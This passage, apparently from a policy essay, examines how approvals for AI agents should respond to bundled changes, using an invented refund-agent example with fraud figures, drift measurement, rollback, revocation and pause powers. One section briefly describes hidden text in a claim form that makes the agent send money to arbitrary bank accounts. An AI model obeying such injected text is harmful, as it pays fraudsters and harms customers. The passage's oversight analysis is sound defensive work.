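Two more rules make the register harder to evade. First, if an entry lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a retest. An owner could still gain by leaving the list empty, because if a critical dependency is listed, the evidence needs a review after a patch to that component and becomes invalid after a major change to it. Second, an approval cannot last longer than the evidence it depends on.

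The register can save a lot of work. In Srivastava's example, a major change to the model invalidates one of four pieces of evidence, requires a retest for another and a review for a third, and leaves the fourth unaffected. But Srivastava, who works alone, has applied the register only to this synthetic example, and nobody has validated it. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost.

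### Three changes to the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has approval for an agent that issues refunds to existing retail customers' payment cards, up to a limit that a server enforces. The approval allows at most 15 lost payments per 10,000 claims, where a lost payment is one that goes to a fraudster and that the retailer cannot recover. The approval relies on evidence from a test on fraudulent claims, a test in which the agent tries to exceed the refund limit, and a drill in which staff must stop a wrongful payment.

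The retailer then fine-tunes the model on a few hundred past cases and classes this as a patch. It also adds a tool that pays into bank accounts and opens the service to business customers, classing both changes as minor. The table shows what Srivastava's scheme would require, using invented ratings for how much each piece of evidence depends on what changed.

| Evidence | Fine-tuning (patch) | Bank payments (minor) | Business customers (minor) |
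|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud test | Critical: review | Relevant: review | Relevant: review |
| Over-limit test | Peripheral: no effect | Critical: retest | Peripheral: no effect |
| Staff drill | Peripheral: no effect | Relevant: review | Peripheral: no effect |

Srivastava's list of components includes models, tools, data and safeguards, but not the people a system serves. Customers belong among the test conditions that each entry records, so the retailer has to list customers as a dependency before the scheme can apply to them.

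All three changes affect the fraud test, yet the retailer never has to rerun it. Three reviewers could each look at one change and correctly conclude that it was acceptable, as these invented figures show:

| Configuration | Fraudulent claims per 10,000 | Share the agent pays | Share not recovered | Lost payments per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 5% | 40% | 2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 100 | 10% | 40% | 4 |
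| Bank payments only | 100 | 5% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Business customers only | 300 | 5% | 40% | 6 |
| All three | 300 | 10% | 90% | 27 |

Any two of the changes together would also stay within the limit, at 9, 12 or 13.5 lost payments, but all three would exceed it.

The result depends heavily on how the retailer classes the fine-tuning. If the retailer had classed it as a minor change, the scheme would have required a new fraud test. Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour broadly, so an approver could reasonably class all fine-tuning as at least a minor change.

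Srivastava leaves users to set a limit on accumulated patches, but the example shows that even three changes can be too many when each is considered separately in the register.

### Rules for bundles

An approver could add five rules, most of which have precedents in older industries such as drugs and medical devices. The table applies each rule separately to the refund agent. The rules and numbers are illustrative.

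| Rule | Application to the refund agent | Does it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the combination that customers will get | The retailer runs the fraud test with all three changes in place | Yes, it finds 27 lost payments |
| Compare with the last approved version | The approval also limits any increase in lost payments to 5 | Only if the retailer makes the changes one at a time |
| Apply the strictest response in the bundle | The over-limit test needs a retest, so the fraud test does too | Only if the rule covers all the evidence together |
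| Escalate when two changes affect one claim | Three reviews of the fraud test become a retest | Yes |
| Cap accumulated change | A patch counts as one point, a minor change as two and a major change as four, with re-review at four points | Yes, the total is five |

The comparison rule matters if the retailer fine-tunes the model first and adds bank payments a month later. Lost payments rise from 2 to 4 and then to 9. The increase from 4 to 9 is within the allowance of 5, but the total increase of 7 since the approval exceeds it. The retailer would have to stop before admitting any business customers.

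The strictest-response rule changes nothing if the retailer applies it to each piece of evidence separately, because every response for the fraud test is a review. Applying it to the whole bundle would mean rerunning the staff drill too, which may be unnecessary.

Escalation takes the least work of the five rules because the retailer needs only the dependency lists to apply it. But it works only alongside the rule about testing the combination. Otherwise the retailer could rerun the fraud test on the fine-tuned model before adding bank payments or business customers, find 4 lost payments and pass.

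In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao suggests an approach that takes less work, which is to give a combined system the lowest of its components' safety scores. This is conservative, as Zhao calls it, only if the components do not make each other worse. For the refund agent, the score would be the worst result for any single change, which is 6 lost payments.

The combined test doesn't have to be very expensive. If the retailer already knows how common fraud is and how much money it recovers, it only has to measure the share of fraudulent claims that the agent pays. With the other two changes in place, that share must stay below about 5.6%. In a test of 500 fraudulent claims, the limit would be about 28 payments, and the fine-tuned agent would clearly fail by making about 50. The test claims must include the kinds of fraud that business customers attempt.

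### Measuring accumulated change

A points system is simple but crude, because a patch that doubles the amount of fraud the agent misses earns one point, the same as a corrected spelling mistake. Measuring the agent's behaviour would be better.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a test for whether an update changes decisions it was not meant to affect. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of that declaration so that nobody can change it later. After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on other inputs and counts how often their decisions differ. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the developer can use ordinary traffic.

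Usama and Qadir found that updates often changed decisions far outside their declared area. Training a Qwen model on medical questions changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, which would have looked reassuring, but 7.7% of the decisions had switched between right and wrong.

They then gave two models a sequence of four updates. By the end, 19.0% of one model's decisions and 41.1% of the other's differed from the original outside all the declared areas. They reduced these figures to 4.3% and 5.8% by *anchoring*, which means training the model to keep its old answers on ordinary prompts while it learns the new task.

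For the anchored models, summing the upper limits for the four updates gave totals of 12.0% and 17.6%, while comparing the final models directly with the originals gave upper limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. An approver with a 10% cap would reject both models using the sums but accept both using the direct comparison. Comparing with the approved version can prevent unnecessary re-reviews as well as detect drift.

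The method suits a refund agent's decisions to pay or refuse, but not its written replies. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches altered the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update could meet the standard.

An overall cap could also miss the harm in the refund example. Fine-tuning makes the agent pay five more fraudulent claims out of every 10,000 claims, which changes only 0.05% of its decisions. The retailer would have to set a separate cap for fraudulent claims, where the same change affects at least 5% of decisions. Even then, the measure would not reflect that bank payments are harder to recover.

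### Choosing a response

If the retailer tests the full combination before release, it can simply hold back one of the changes. If the changes are already live, the approval should specify how to respond. One possible scheme is:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Evidence may no longer apply, but there is no sign of serious harm | Re-review by a fixed date, with no further changes until then |
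| Switching off one function or excluding one group would remove the excess risk | Restrict |
| A recent change caused the problem and the earlier version still suits current conditions | Roll back |
| No acceptable configuration remains, or the approval relied on false evidence | Revoke |

For the refund agent, reversing any one of the three changes would bring lost payments back within the limit. Excluding business customers would leave the most room for error, with 9 lost payments, compared with 12 for switching off bank payments and 13.5 for undoing the fine-tuning. The retailer still needs evidence for whichever configuration it chooses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly says that a system running with reduced functions needs its own explicit limits.

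*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes routinely restricting an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them stops applying. The permissions can be restored when the evidence applies again. For example, a trading agent tested in normal markets might need human approval for its trades during a crash, even though the agent hasn't changed.

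Shajari's design also covers actions already under way. If the retailer switches off bank payments at noon, payments that the agent approved at 11:55 may still be queued. Each permission would have a version number, and the payment service would reject any payment approved under an old version. Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading.

Rollback can fail even after the developer has removed an update's code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that memories and other stored data can preserve the update's influence. If the fine-tuned refund agent wrote notes about customers for a month, the restored model would read them, so the retailer would have to delete or check the notes too.

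The earlier version may also be no better suited to current conditions. In an example from Zhao, a chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and the system automatically restores the earlier version because the rate has passed 4%. But the likely cause is that users have started asking about topics missing from the chatbot's knowledge base, and the earlier version might handle those questions no better.

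Revoking an approval requires a fallback, such as staff who can process refunds by hand. Stopping some systems suddenly is dangerous. A robot supporting a person, for instance, must reach a stable position before it stops.

### Who should hold the power

Srivastava's register indicates when a decision is needed but leaves the decision to the approver. If the system could cause severe or irreversible harm, the approver cannot be the person responsible for the evaluation or the owner of the business that uses the system. This separation matters for bundles because a team that wants to release three changes has an incentive to describe them as unrelated.

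Saparning would go further and let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation. A dangerous system would then be less likely to stay in use because one body was slow or had a conflict of interest, but mistaken shutdowns would become more likely. An insurer might withdraw permission too readily, because it pays for certain losses and gains nothing from a system's benefits to users. It might also ignore harms that its policy does not cover.

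An approval could let many people pause a system but only a few restart it. A mistaken pause of the refund agent delays some refunds, while a mistaken restart sends money to fraudsters. The retailer could therefore allow any duty manager to switch off bank payments, and require someone outside the refunds team to approve turning them back on. This arrangement is harder to justify when a pause could cause serious harm, as with a hospital alarm system. The people who can pause such a system also need a tested replacement for it.

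### Urgent security fixes

Suppose an attacker discovers that hidden text in a claim form can make the agent send money to any bank account. The retailer has a filter that blocks the text, but testing the filter with the rest of the system would take a week. Waiting would leave customers exposed, but a general exemption for security fixes would let the retailer pass off other changes as security fixes.

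Srivastava's rules allow exceptions if someone records the reason, the approver and an expiry date. Untested claims still count as untested under an exception. The retailer could install the filter immediately under a seven-day exception that covers only the filter, and run the combined tests during that week.

The approval also has to specify what happens if the retailer misses the deadline. Removing the filter would expose customers to the attack again, so a safer rule would keep the filter and switch off bank payments until the tests are complete. If switching off bank payments alone would block the attack, the retailer should do that first and may not need an exception.

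### A sample approval

An approval for the refund agent might contain these terms:

- It covers the named versions of the model, prompt and tools, refunds to cards, the server's refund limit and existing retail customers.
- It relies on the fraud test, the over-limit test and the staff drill, and a register lists what each depends on.
- Lost payments must not exceed 15 per 10,000 claims or rise by more than 5 above the approved version's rate.
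- A new payment method or customer group requires re-review before use. So do two changes that affect the same claim, or four points of accumulated change.
- Each re-review tests the configuration that customers will get.
- If the agent exceeds a limit in live use, the duty manager restricts or rolls it back the same day. Only the approver can restore the function.
- The approval expires after 180 days even if the retailer has recorded no changes.

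The expiry date is a backstop for changes that nobody recorded, including a supplier's unannounced updates. How long the approval should last is a matter of judgement. Srivastava suggests a maximum of 90 to 365 days, depending on the risk, but offers these figures only as illustrations.

### Missed hazards, delay and tired reviewers

Strict rules catch more dangerous combinations but delay useful changes and cost money. The retailer can roughly compare the costs and benefits. Suppose a combined test costs €5,000, including the delay, and detects 90% of harmful bundles. The agent handles 100,000 claims a month, and a harmful bundle causes 25 extra lost payments per 10,000 claims, each worth €100. The bundle would therefore lose the retailer €25,000 a month.

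If the retailer would otherwise take three months to notice a harmful bundle, the test is worth its cost when at least 7.4% of bundles are harmful. If monitoring would reveal the problem within a week, that threshold rises to about 95%. Fast detection can therefore justify fewer tests before release, but only for losses that the retailer can afford and reverse. The calculation does not apply to deaths or other irreversible harm, and it leaves out losses to anyone but the retailer.

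Too many reviews can also make each one less useful, because reviewers who see dozens of harmless changes for every dangerous one may start approving everything. Srivastava treats very short review times combined with approval of nearly every change as a sign of this. A better check is to insert known errors into the reviewers' normal workload and count how many they catch. The retailer should also count how many good changes they reject, since a reviewer who blocks everything would catch every error.

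A quick first check can reduce the number of full evaluations. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) proposes one for agents that choose among many tools. When the set of tools changes, the developer runs a fixed list of requests through the search step that shortlists tools and measures how much the shortlists change. The developer repeats the full evaluation only if the change exceeds a threshold. This check would show whether the new bank tool displaces the card-refund tool, but not whether the retailer can recover the money, so a small change in the shortlists should not cancel a retest that another rule requires.

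After a year with no recorded harm, the retailer may want to relax the rules, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that such a record may only reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. The results of the combined tests would be better evidence. If 100 similar bundles all passed, the retailer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such bundles would fail. That is below the 7.4% at which testing becomes worthwhile in the example, so the retailer could reasonably test a random sample of such bundles instead of every one.
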